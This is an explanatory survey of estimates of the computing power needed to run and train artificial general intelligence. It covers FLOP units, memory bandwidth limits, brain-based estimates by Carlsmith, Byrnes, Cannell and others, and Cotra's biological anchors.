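# How much computing power AGI will need: the estimates, the bets and how to settle them

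## What "the compute needed for AGI" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. One old way to forecast its arrival is to estimate how much computing power it needs and when that much will exist. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made the classic forecasts of this kind by asking when computers would equal the human brain. Looking back at them in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Joe Carlsmith raises the basic objection that a computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right software, which might be very hard to create. Later forecasters answer part of the objection by also counting the computation used in training, which is how developers now get software that nobody knows how to write by hand. The published estimates differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Some of that spread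 reflects real disagreement about brains and algorithms, but a good deal of it comes from people using the same phrase for several different quantities.

### Amounts and speeds

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored much like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures how fast hardware computes, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. The two are easy to confuse because some papers write "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed.

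A third unit, the petaFLOP/s-day, is an amount of computation, though its name suggests a rate. It is the number of operations a machine completes in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 8.64e19 in the usual shorthand. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this value. The research group Epoch AI rounds it to 1e20 in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, which is close enough for most purposes here.

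A single gaming card gives a sense of scale. The RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022 at $1,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets*. NVIDIA's specification, *GeForce RTX 4090* (2022), lists its speed as 83 trillion operations a second, or 8.3e13 FLOP/s. If the card never stopped or waited for data, it would deliver about 2.6e21 FLOP in a year (about 31.5 million seconds), or some 30 petaFLOP/s-days.

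That ceiling holds for numbers stored in 32 bits. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090* lists 82.6 trillion operations a second for 32-bit numbers, 165.2 trillion for 16-bit numbers and 660.6 trillion on the card's tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The card's yearly ceiling is therefore 2.6e21, 5.2e21 or 2.1e22 FLOP, depending on which figure is used. Epoch AI doesn't correct for precision in its database of AI models, as it explains in *Estimation*, so a careless comparison can be off by a factor of eight.

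### Training a system and running it

Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a finished system. Running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate it, usually at the speed of a human thinker. Hardware that can run an AI may be far too small to train it, because training means running the system many times. Carlsmith points out, for example, that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, trained on about five million games.

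Outsiders have two ways to work out how much computation a training run took. If they know the design of the model, they can count operations. For a dense language model, one that uses all of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on every token (a word or piece of a word), the rule is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The six comes from Kaplan and colleagues. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter, takes about twice as many, or four more. The rule leaves out work that grows with the length of the text the model is reading, which was a small share of the total in the models Kaplan's team studied. The rule also needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their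 sub-networks. For these, Epoch AI counts only the active parameters.

If the design is secret but the hardware is not, the other rule applies:

**training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for large runs on many chips. The rest is lost while chips wait for data from memory or from other chips.

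Both rules have entered European law in practice, because the EU's AI Act attaches duties to training compute. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), regulators presume that a model is general-purpose above 1e23 FLOP and that it carries systemic risk above 1e25. (The gaming card above would need about 38 years to reach the lower threshold and 3,800 to reach the higher.) The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include worked examples. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used 6 × 3.8e9 × 3.3e12, or about 7.5e22 FLOP. Another, with one billion parameters, used 370,000 hours of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chip, or 6.5e23 FLOP at 989 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 50%. The smaller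 model used almost nine times as much computation, so the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute.

Which computation counts towards the total is partly a matter of convention. The European Commission counts the computation spent on generating private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer discards. It leaves out failed experiments, exploratory research and the training of any larger model that a smaller one learns from. Those exclusions make sense for a regulator classifying a finished product. They matter more for AGI, because the research leading up to the final training run could use far more compute than the run itself, and because counting only a small model's own training would understate the compute needed to produce it if it learned from a huge one.

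Compute estimates are imprecise even for systems that exist. The Commission asks developers, who have their own records, to be accurate to within 30%. Epoch AI, working from outside, grades its estimates by whether they might be off by a factor of 3, 10 or 31, and its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 is in the least precise grade. A forecast for a system that does not exist yet can't be expected to be more precise.

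The counting rule also relates the compute for training a model to the compute for running it. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so training a model takes as much arithmetic as using it to produce three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the 3.8-billion-parameter model, that is about ten trillion tokens. Counting each token as a word, producing them at human reading speed, three or four words a second, would take roughly 90,000 years.

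AI takes far more computation to train, relative to a year of its work, than a person does. The AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), observes that raising a child into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the brain computation of one year of the engineer's work, while Holden Karnofsky's corresponding figure for AI is "several hundred million". Byrnes admits he has no great explanation for the gap, which affects how many copies of an AGI could run once it is trained. By arithmetic alone, a cluster of chips that trained an AGI in three months could then run about 80 copies at human speed if the ratio is 20, and more than a billion if it is 300 million.

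### Memory can run out first

"Going by arithmetic alone" is a serious restriction, because a chip can compute only on numbers that have reached it, and a model's parameters sit in separate memory. Computation is therefore also limited by the memory's capacity, which is how much it holds, and its bandwidth, which is how many bytes per second it can pass to the processor.

A language model with 70 billion parameters needs about 2 × 70e9 × 20, or 2.8e12 FLOP/s, to write 20 tokens a second for one user. An RTX 4090 can do about thirty times that. But at two bytes each, the parameters fill 140 GB, and the card has 24 GB of memory, so it takes six cards just to hold the model. One card also has too little memory bandwidth. Each new token requires reading all the parameters, so the memory has to supply 2,800 GB a second, and the card's memory supplies 1,008. Storing each parameter in four bits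 would cut the requirements to 700 GB a second, which the card can supply, and 35 GB of memory, which is still more than it has.

To tell whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth limits a program, engineers compare the number of operations it does on each byte fetched with the number the chip must do to stay busy. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) calls the second number the ridge point, and it equals the chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. The ridge point is about 82 for the RTX 4090, but a language model writing for one user does only about one operation per byte, so bandwidth is the limit. In *MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool for machine-learning hardware, 10% more bandwidth cuts the delay per token by 8.8% for a model with 8 billion parameters, while 10% more arithmetic speed doesn't change it.

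The problem eases when a chip serves many users together, because it can use each parameter it fetches for all of them. It also eases when the model reads a prompt, because it can process all the tokens in parallel. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that the language model Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation for writing as for reading. So a single AGI thinking at home on a single card would be close to the worst case if it worked like today's language models.

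The imbalance has been growing. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while their bandwidth grew only 17-fold, and they expect the gap to widen. By May 2026 memory made up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Yet most AGI forecasts count only FLOP and FLOP/s. Carlsmith concedes that this focus is narrow but defends it, arguing that FLOP/s feed into estimates of training cost. That seems fair for training, but an estimate of what a small machine needs to run an AGI should include memory as well as FLOP/s.

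### Which AGI, how polished, and with whose methods?

The compute requirement also depends on what the system must do. Carlsmith asks how much compute would be enough for any cognitive task the brain can perform. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considers transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary, her target is one trained model that would have that effect when many copies of it run. Byrnes's target is a system that can invent new science as well as John von Neumann could.

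A lower bar for AGI does not always come with a lower compute estimate. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3e17 FLOP/s for human-parity AGI, 3,000 times his own brain-based figure of 1e14, although the Metaculus bar was much lower than his. One explanation he considers is that a giant language model might clear the Metaculus bar by brute force, while his own bar requires new ideas that could let the eventual system run on much less compute.

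The compute needed also depends on how long engineers have had to improve the system. The first AGI might barely run on the largest cluster in the world, and its successor a few years later might run on a desktop computer. Byrnes estimates the compute needed three years after the method becomes widely known. The Metaculus question allows five years from the first demonstration. Those delays may matter a great deal, because language models have shrunk quickly. In 2025 Epoch AI found that one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks and that the real lag may be longer.

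Neither kind of estimate gives the least computation that could do the job. Carlsmith compares estimates that start from the brain to counting the bricks in the one bridge you know. If you find 100,000, you have learned that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how few a better engineer would need.

Finally, the compute needed for AGI depends on which year's methods are assumed. Cotra estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and separately accounts for later algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for the same result. Other forecasters use a single measure, "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since some reference year. Either approach works, but mixing them can count the same progress twice, as when someone takes an estimate that already assumes the methods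 of 2035 and lowers it further for progress up to 2035.

### Why the number matters

Which compute figure matters depends on why one is asking. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on the training compute of the first system, because forecasters like Cotra treat compute as the main bottleneck and ask in which year a developer could afford enough. Whether governments can limit who builds AGI by monitoring or restricting hardware may depend mainly on the compute needed to run a later, efficient system. Byrnes finds such control more plausible if an AGI needs thousands of high-end chips than if it can run on one gaming PC, and he doubts that expensive training would protect anyone for long, since he expects the trained parameters to leak sooner or later. If a new method arrives suddenly, the concern is the "compute overhang", the stock of existing chips that could run it immediately. That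 stock is growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026. Some people, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have argued that reaching AGI sooner is safer because fewer chips would be available to run it. Byrnes gives this argument little weight because, if a gaming card is enough, the world already had plenty of them in 2023.

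## How much compute it might take to run a human-level AI

One of the first numerical guesses at the machine an artificial mind would need was a figure for memory. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a billion binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes, would do well in typed conversation. An average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling it from a person after five minutes. The roboticist Hans Moravec turned to speed in 1988. He put the work of the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye, at 1e9 calculations a second and scaled that up to 1e14 for the whole brain, according to the survey of earlier estimates by Joe Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

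Later estimates cover about fifteen orders of magnitude. The lowest is from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks an Intel 286 would probably be enough if a superintelligence wrote the software. That chip, from 1982, executed about a million instructions a second. The highest is from Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who put the brain at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. Almost everyone in between also starts from the brain, but they disagree about what to count in it.

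### Four ways to get a number out of a brain

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which counts the signals passing between brain cells and estimates how much arithmetic it would take to reproduce their effect. This method gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

The functional method estimates the compute needed to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. Moravec's retina estimate is the classic case. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates movement, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to the light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need far more arithmetic, perhaps 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina alone. The brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares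 mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's figure gives 1e12 to 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, while scaling up the neural network figures gives 1e16 to 1e20, so the estimates span eight orders of magnitude.

In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 1e9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the classifier would need about 1e10 FLOP/s to keep up. Carlsmith's middle case assumes that this task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01–0.1% of the brain, and that fully matching human performance at it would take 100 times as much compute. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s. His other cases range from 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, and he calls the inputs "very made-up".

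The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set a ceiling of around 1e19 to 7e21 FLOP/s. The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. In one version, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the brain looks no better than a V100, a data-centre chip that performs about 1e14 FLOP/s. In another, the research group AI Impacts estimates that signals cross 2e13 to 6e14 connections a second in the brain, multiplies by the 500 to 600 FLOP that supercomputers perform for each such crossing, and gets 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith hadn't vetted either estimate.

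He thinks 1e15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 1e21 FLOP/s. He presents this as a bet. He trained in philosophy, and he thinks the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures. The state of neuroscience is another reason for caution. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple 1970s microprocessor. They found structure in the data but couldn't recover how the chip processes information, even though they could observe every part of it.

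### Synapses, spikes and operations

A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels down a fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. At each synapse the spike can release chemicals that make the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The simplest model of this adds one number, the strength of the synapse, to a running total in the receiving neuron. That costs about one FLOP, so the mechanistic estimate is:

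**running compute ≈ synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse**

Carlsmith assumes that the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, for a total of 1e13 to 1e15 a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike a synapse receives, with the higher figure leaving room for complications. This gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

The formula covers only the arrival of spikes. Carlsmith separately estimates the compute needed to determine whether a neuron fires, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons. That gives a total of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s again, so adding it hardly changes the range. He is less sure about learning, which changes the strength of synapses over time, but thinks it plausibly fits in the same range. Chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, electric fields and the brain's non-neuronal cells also carry signals.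 Carlsmith thinks these may matter for what the brain does without adding much to the compute needed, because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

The choice of neuron model can change the estimate by two orders of magnitude. Anders Sandberg compares two models in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016). The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the currents of charged atoms across the cell's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP to simulate one neuron for a millisecond. A simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and may reproduce the right behaviour. Simulating 1e11 neurons in real time would therefore take 1.2e17 FLOP/s with the first model and 1.3e15 with the second. Simulating the chemistry as well can raise the estimate much further. In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the compute needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. Their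 estimates ranged from 1e15 FLOP/s, for the average activity of groups of neurons, to 1e43, for the random behaviour of single molecules.

The firing rate used to be another large source of disagreement, but it is one of the few factors for which physical evidence narrows the range. Ralph Merkle assumed about 10 spikes a second in 1989, and Bostrom assumed 100 in 1998. Sandberg's energy estimates make both look too high, because an average above about 3 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain consumes.

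A more recent paper, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), adopts 1e16 FLOP/s and gives 1e15 to 1e17 as the range in the literature. It gets the low end by counting only the spikes that cross synapses, and higher values by adding the processing in dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals, and then slower chemical and non-neuronal processes. Carlsmith thinks those slower processes add little, so the reason for the spread is also in dispute. The 2026 paper takes its synapse figures from studies published in 2005 and 2015.

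### One gaming card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's formula and chooses a low value for each factor. He uses 1e14 synapses. He says the higher count comes partly from a number that a speaker gave in a talk without explaining it, and partly from a calculation that gives every neuron the thousands of synapses found on one large type in the cortex. He thinks 0.1 spikes a second is a better guess than 1 but keeps both, which gives 1e13 to 1e14 events a second. He then allows one FLOP per event because, on one theory he finds plausible, the dendrites and synapses of the main cortical neurons do the equivalent of a few ANDs and ORs, which is less than a floating-point operation.

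This gives 1e14 FLOP/s at most, which Byrnes considers generous. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate a pocket calculator transistor by transistor while the simulated calculator multiplies them, which is orders of magnitude slower. Byrnes thinks that counting synapses is like estimating the compute needed for the simulation. Programmers who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly for a chip, and he guesses that this would take about 100 times less compute, though he openly offers no justification for that figure.

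In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to reproduce its behaviour perfectly struggled to make his emulator run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s rougher emulators ran the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines. The example shows that exact emulation can take far more computing power than rough emulation. It is less clear that the brain allows the same saving, because the people who wrote the rougher emulators could find out how the console worked and see at once when a game looked wrong. Byrnes's question assumes that somebody already understands the brain's method, so his factor of 100 can't be tested until somebody does.

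Byrnes's estimate of 1e14 FLOP/s is about the speed of an RTX 4090, so he gives 75% odds that one gaming PC with this card can run a von Neumann-level AGI at human speed, once engineers have had three years to improve a widely known method. He gives 85% odds that a top gaming PC from 2033 can run it at at least a fifth of human speed. If he is wrong, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation and make up for it with brute force.

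### What has to be in memory

Byrnes's case also depends on the card having enough memory to hold whatever the AGI knows. He estimates that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes. He thinks GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, would compress to 100 gigabytes, and he guesses that it contains 100 times as much knowledge as a person has about the subjects it covers, such as vocabulary, grammar, celebrity gossip and insects. A person's knowledge of those subjects would then take up about one gigabyte. He assigns that knowledge to about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. A person would accumulate the same amount by permanently storing 100 bits a second for 25 years, which he thinks is too much, if anything.

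The card's memory supplies about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could deliver all 10 gigabytes of the AGI's knowledge 100 times a second. But 10 gigabytes spread across the brain's 1e14 synapses is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which seems very wasteful. Byrnes's explanation is that synapses calculate as well as store information. If a fact is needed in a thousand calculations, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it, while a computer can store it once and look it up a thousand times.

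Byrnes corrected the estimate in June 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 or more books almost word for word, including telephone directories. Stored efficiently as text, those books might take up 3 gigabytes, but the figure could be much higher, and Byrnes now prefers a limit of 100 gigabytes for the brain. He also conceded that he had confused the amount of useful information a brain holds with its capacity. A learning system may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of the many hypotheses it hasn't yet ruled out.

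Byrnes left his estimates of 75% and 85% unchanged because he had allowed for errors of this size. But the correction matters for this card, which has only 24 gigabytes of memory and couldn't hold 100. Even a card that could hold them would read them only ten times a second at the same bandwidth. His remaining defence is that most memories lie dormant at any moment, which is why people need reminding of things they know. An AGI that worked the same way could keep most of its knowledge in the PC's slower main memory. That seems plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody knows what algorithm an AGI would use.

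Jacob Cannell, who has written his own forecasts of brain-like AI, disputed both halves of Byrnes's argument in a reply. He accepts the figure of 1e14 synaptic events a second but objects that they are scattered, while a graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers. Each neuron connects to a small fraction of its neighbours, so writing the connections out as a full grid takes at least ten times as many entries as there are synapses, and most of them are zeros. The card would have to process all 1e15 entries 100 times a second, because it can't skip the synapses where nothing happened. That is 1e17 operations a second for the same brain activity, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

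Cannell's other objection is about memory bandwidth. An AGI running alone uses each synaptic strength once per step, so every operation needs about one new byte from memory. At 1e14 operations a second, that is 1e14 bytes a second. One RTX 4090 supplies 1e12, so one AGI would need a hundred cards. His better-known figure of about 1,000 GPUs is for training an AGI, and it is also based on memory rather than arithmetic. Memory capacity alone gives a similar number, since storing the brain's 1e14 synapses at one byte each takes 100 terabytes, or about 1,250 data-centre cards with 80 gigabytes each.

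As with language models, the hundred cards could run many identical copies of an AI at once. The copies could share each byte the cards fetch from memory, so each copy would need fewer cards. But this would work only if the copies stayed identical, and Byrnes expects a real AGI to keep adjusting its parameters as it works.

Byrnes's main answer to Cannell is that a chip doesn't need one simulated synapse for each real one. If the useful contents of the brain compress to 100 gigabytes, the program can work on the compressed version. Cannell replies that compact storage requires more arithmetic. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but it has to use all its parameters to compute a single point. A lookup table takes far more space but finds the point almost at once. He thinks the brain is like the table, and that compressing it to fit on a small card would increase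 the number of operations.

To test this, Byrnes compared the brain with GPT-3. If bulky storage saves arithmetic, the brain should need fewer operations per thought. He estimates that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3e11 FLOP and is roughly equivalent to having a thought. If the whole brain runs at 1e14 FLOP/s, the tenth of the cortex that handles such thoughts would use 3e12 FLOP in 0.3 seconds, ten times as much as GPT-3. But the two passes take six operations for each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, or about 1e12 FLOP, which cuts GPT-3's advantage to a factor of three. Cannell, using his own figures, concludes that the two are equal. The length of a thought and the share of the cortex are both guesses, so the comparison can't show whether Byrnes or Cannell is right.

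### The energy argument

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, used a different argument to reach a high figure. He was defending the site's median forecast of 3e17 FLOP/s, and Byrnes found no other specific argument for so high a number in the discussion there. Aguirre appeals to Landauer's principle, which Rolf Landauer formulated in 1961 (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Under this principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, that is about 3e-21 joules.

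The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most about 7e21 bit erasures a second. If each FLOP erased a single bit, the ceiling would also be about 7e21 FLOP/s. Real arithmetic erases more bits per FLOP, and Carlsmith puts the ceiling at about 1e21 FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers and 1e19 for current multiplier circuits. Aguirre would be surprised if evolution had not come within a couple of orders of magnitude of the limit. Dividing the ceilings by 100 gives a range of about 1e17 to 7e19 FLOP/s, and the Metaculus median is near the bottom of that range.

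Byrnes sees no reason to think the brain is anywhere near the Landauer limit. When a spike travels along a fibre, the cell uses energy to pump charged atoms in proportion to the fibre's length, but the spike only moves a bit from one place to another, which doesn't require erasing anything. A typical spike in the cortex releases 1e10 to 1e11 times kT. If the brain were close to the limit, each spike would be doing the work of millions of FLOP, which he doesn't believe. The energy figures in *Energetics of the brain and AI* support his view. Maintaining the resting charge of neurons and other brain cells takes 38% of the brain's energy, spikes take about 13%, and releasing and recycling the chemicals at synapses, including the associated movements of calcium, takes about 1%.

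Carlsmith notes that the argument also doesn't set a strict ceiling, because a computer can in theory do arbitrarily complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. He still thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more computation than the limit suggests, partly because several experts were confident that it wouldn't. If he is right, the brain's energy supply is a reason to doubt figures far above 1e21, but it gives hardly any reason to prefer 1e17 to 1e14.

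### A hundred thousand times more

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, think the usual estimates miss most of what neurons do. Allyn-Feuer is a bioinformatician who works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was then a research engineer at OpenAI. They start with 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s, a range they take from Carlsmith and from Ajeya Cotra's report on transformative AI. They multiply this by a thousand because neurons are complicated and by another hundred because neurons compute even when they are silent, which gives 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. On their assumption that an H100 does about 1e15 useful operations a second, one AGI would need 100,000 to a million H100s.

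The factor of a thousand comes mainly from an experiment by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of one pyramidal neuron, the most common kind in the cortex, and needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to do it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that a synapse contains hundreds of proteins, which it wouldn't need if it only stored a single number.

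Carlsmith knew of the experiment and agreed that it could point to about 1e21 FLOP/s for the brain. He counts it among the reasons his range may be too low, but finds the reasons it may be too high stronger. The size of a network that imitates a neuron shows how much computing is enough to copy the neuron's behaviour in detail, but thinking may not need all that detail, just as multiplication isn't hard merely because a calculator has thousands of transistors. Synapses also have to grow and maintain themselves, so their proteins may do much besides computing. The experiment is still the best evidence for a high number, and it would stop being evidence only if a simpler model were shown to do the neuron's job.

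The argument for the factor of a hundred is weaker. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders object that Cotra and Carlsmith count only the moments when neurons fire, which they compare to measuring the size of a file by counting its ones. A neuron can fire about 100 times a second, and whether it fires has to be computed each time, even when the result is that it doesn't. This is a fair objection to counting spikes alone, but Carlsmith separately allows for that decision in the 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron described above. The decision is made once per neuron, and there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so repeating it 100 times a second doesn't multiply the whole estimate by 100. It would if a program had to revisit every synapse each time, but that would be because of the hardware problem Cannell describes. One of Byrnes's readers, an engineer who works on AI chips, got 6.8e16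 operations a second this way, by updating 1,000 synapses on each of 68 billion neurons 1,000 times a second. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, likewise argues for about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which would put the brain at 1e17 FLOP/s or more.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give 80% odds that the compute an AGI needs is within four orders of magnitude, in either direction, of their brain figure of 1e20 FLOP/s. A system at 1e17 FLOP/s would fall inside that range. Existing AI gives some reason to look towards the lower end. The 70-billion-parameter language model in the earlier example writes with about 2.8e12 FLOP/s, less than a ten-millionth of the brain figure. Such models lack much of what a person can do, but fluent writing evidently needs far less compute than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to the brain.

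### The 286

Yudkowsky's claim is about the best possible software. In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that a superintelligence could probably program a 286 computer to have human-equivalent intelligence at human speed, perhaps with some loss of fine motor control. He also wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could eventually do it on a home computer from 1995, though getting close to that limit might take them a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim.

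The closest thing to an argument is that some tasks that look hard need little computation. Christiano observed in 2018 that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess. Byrnes did a rough check and found this plausible, since a network with fewer than 50 million parameters plays superhuman chess and a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Evolution hardly selected people for chess or for science. But as Christiano himself said, we don't know how far science resembles chess in needing little computation.

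One objection to the 286, which Byrnes found in a reader's comment, is that seeing in real time takes at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. A modest video of 640 by 480 pixels at 24 frames a second contains about 7.4 million pixels a second. A 286 ran at roughly 6 to 12 million cycles a second, so it would have almost no capacity left for anything else. The objection applies only if the AGI has to see as people do. A program that reads text and does mathematics receives perhaps a few dozen bytes a second.

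Memory is harder to get around. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, about an eighth of what Turing thought necessary for five minutes of conversation. Byrnes suspects the world is too complicated for 16 megabytes of knowledge to support human-equivalent performance. A program can sometimes store less by recomputing things when it needs them, but that takes speed, and the 286 is slow. These objections are weaker for the 1995 computer, but Byrnes doesn't pursue that case, because gaming cards are common enough that a lower requirement would change little in practice.

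The table traces each disagreement to the factor behind it. The effects overlap, so multiplying them together would count some of them twice.

| Factor | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Effect on the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | Byrnes: 1e14 | Carlsmith's upper value: 1e15 | 10 times |
| Average firing rate | Carlsmith and Byrnes: 0.1–1 a second | Merkle: 10; Bostrom: 100 | 10 to 1,000 times |
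| FLOP per spike at a synapse | Byrnes: 1 | Carlsmith's upper value: 100 | 100 times |
| Complexity of a neuron | Carlsmith: simple models are probably enough | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders: an artificial network for each neuron | about 1,000 times |
| When a synapse costs arithmetic | Carlsmith: when a spike arrives | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders: 100 times a second | about 100 times |
| Fit between brain circuits and graphics cards | Byrnes: rewrite the method for the chip | Cannell: process every synapse, including the zeros | 1,000 times |
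| Memory | Byrnes: 10, later 100 gigabytes | One byte per synapse: 100 terabytes | 1,000 to 10,000 times the memory |
| Closeness to the Landauer limit | Byrnes: no reason to expect it | Aguirre: within a factor of about 100 | 1,000 times or more |
| Quality of the software | Yudkowsky: written by a superintelligence | Byrnes: three years of human work | about 100 million times |

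## How much compute it might take to train a human-level AI

Even if an AGI could run on one gaming card, it would have to be trained first. Estimates of the training compute range from about 1e24 FLOP, roughly what a human brain does from birth to adulthood, to more than 1e41 FLOP. Most of the disagreement is about how much experience a machine needs to become competent.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gives the most influential estimate of the compute needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Cotra considers six ways to base the estimate on biology, works out a range for each, and weights them by how likely she thinks each is to be right.

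### A childhood, a genome and all of evolution

The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain does between birth and its most productive years. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a billion seconds (about 32 years) comes to 1e24 FLOP. Cotra doubts that 2020 methods could learn as efficiently as a child. GPT-3 had been trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, had played for about 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, objects and language, which a machine would have to learn. Cotra "somewhat arbitrarily" sets her median a thousand times higher than the anchor, at 1e27 FLOP.

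She then raises the median again, to 1e28 FLOP, by ruling out anything below 1e23 FLOP and discounting values up to 1e27. AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. She reasons that if ten or a hundred times as much compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have paid for it already. She gives this anchor a weight of only 5%.

The evolution anchor is the computation done by every nervous system since neurons first appeared some 600 million years ago, or about 1e16 seconds. Most of our ancestors over that time were tiny, so Cotra assumes a population of 1e21 animals, each with the computing power of a small worm, about 1e4 FLOP/s. Together they perform 1e25 FLOP per second, or 1e41 FLOP over the whole period. Natural selection is an inefficient search, because populations are far larger than a search needs and survival depends partly on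 luck. Cotra does not lower the estimate to account for this, partly to make up for what it omits, such as evolution before neurons. She gives this anchor a weight of 10%.

The genome anchor is based on the observation that evolution selected a compact set of instructions for growing a brain, rather than setting each synapse separately. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so a human-level model might also need only about 7.5e8 parameters, while still doing as much computation per second as a brain. Cotra's median estimate for this anchor is 3e33 FLOP, and she gives the anchor a weight of 10%.

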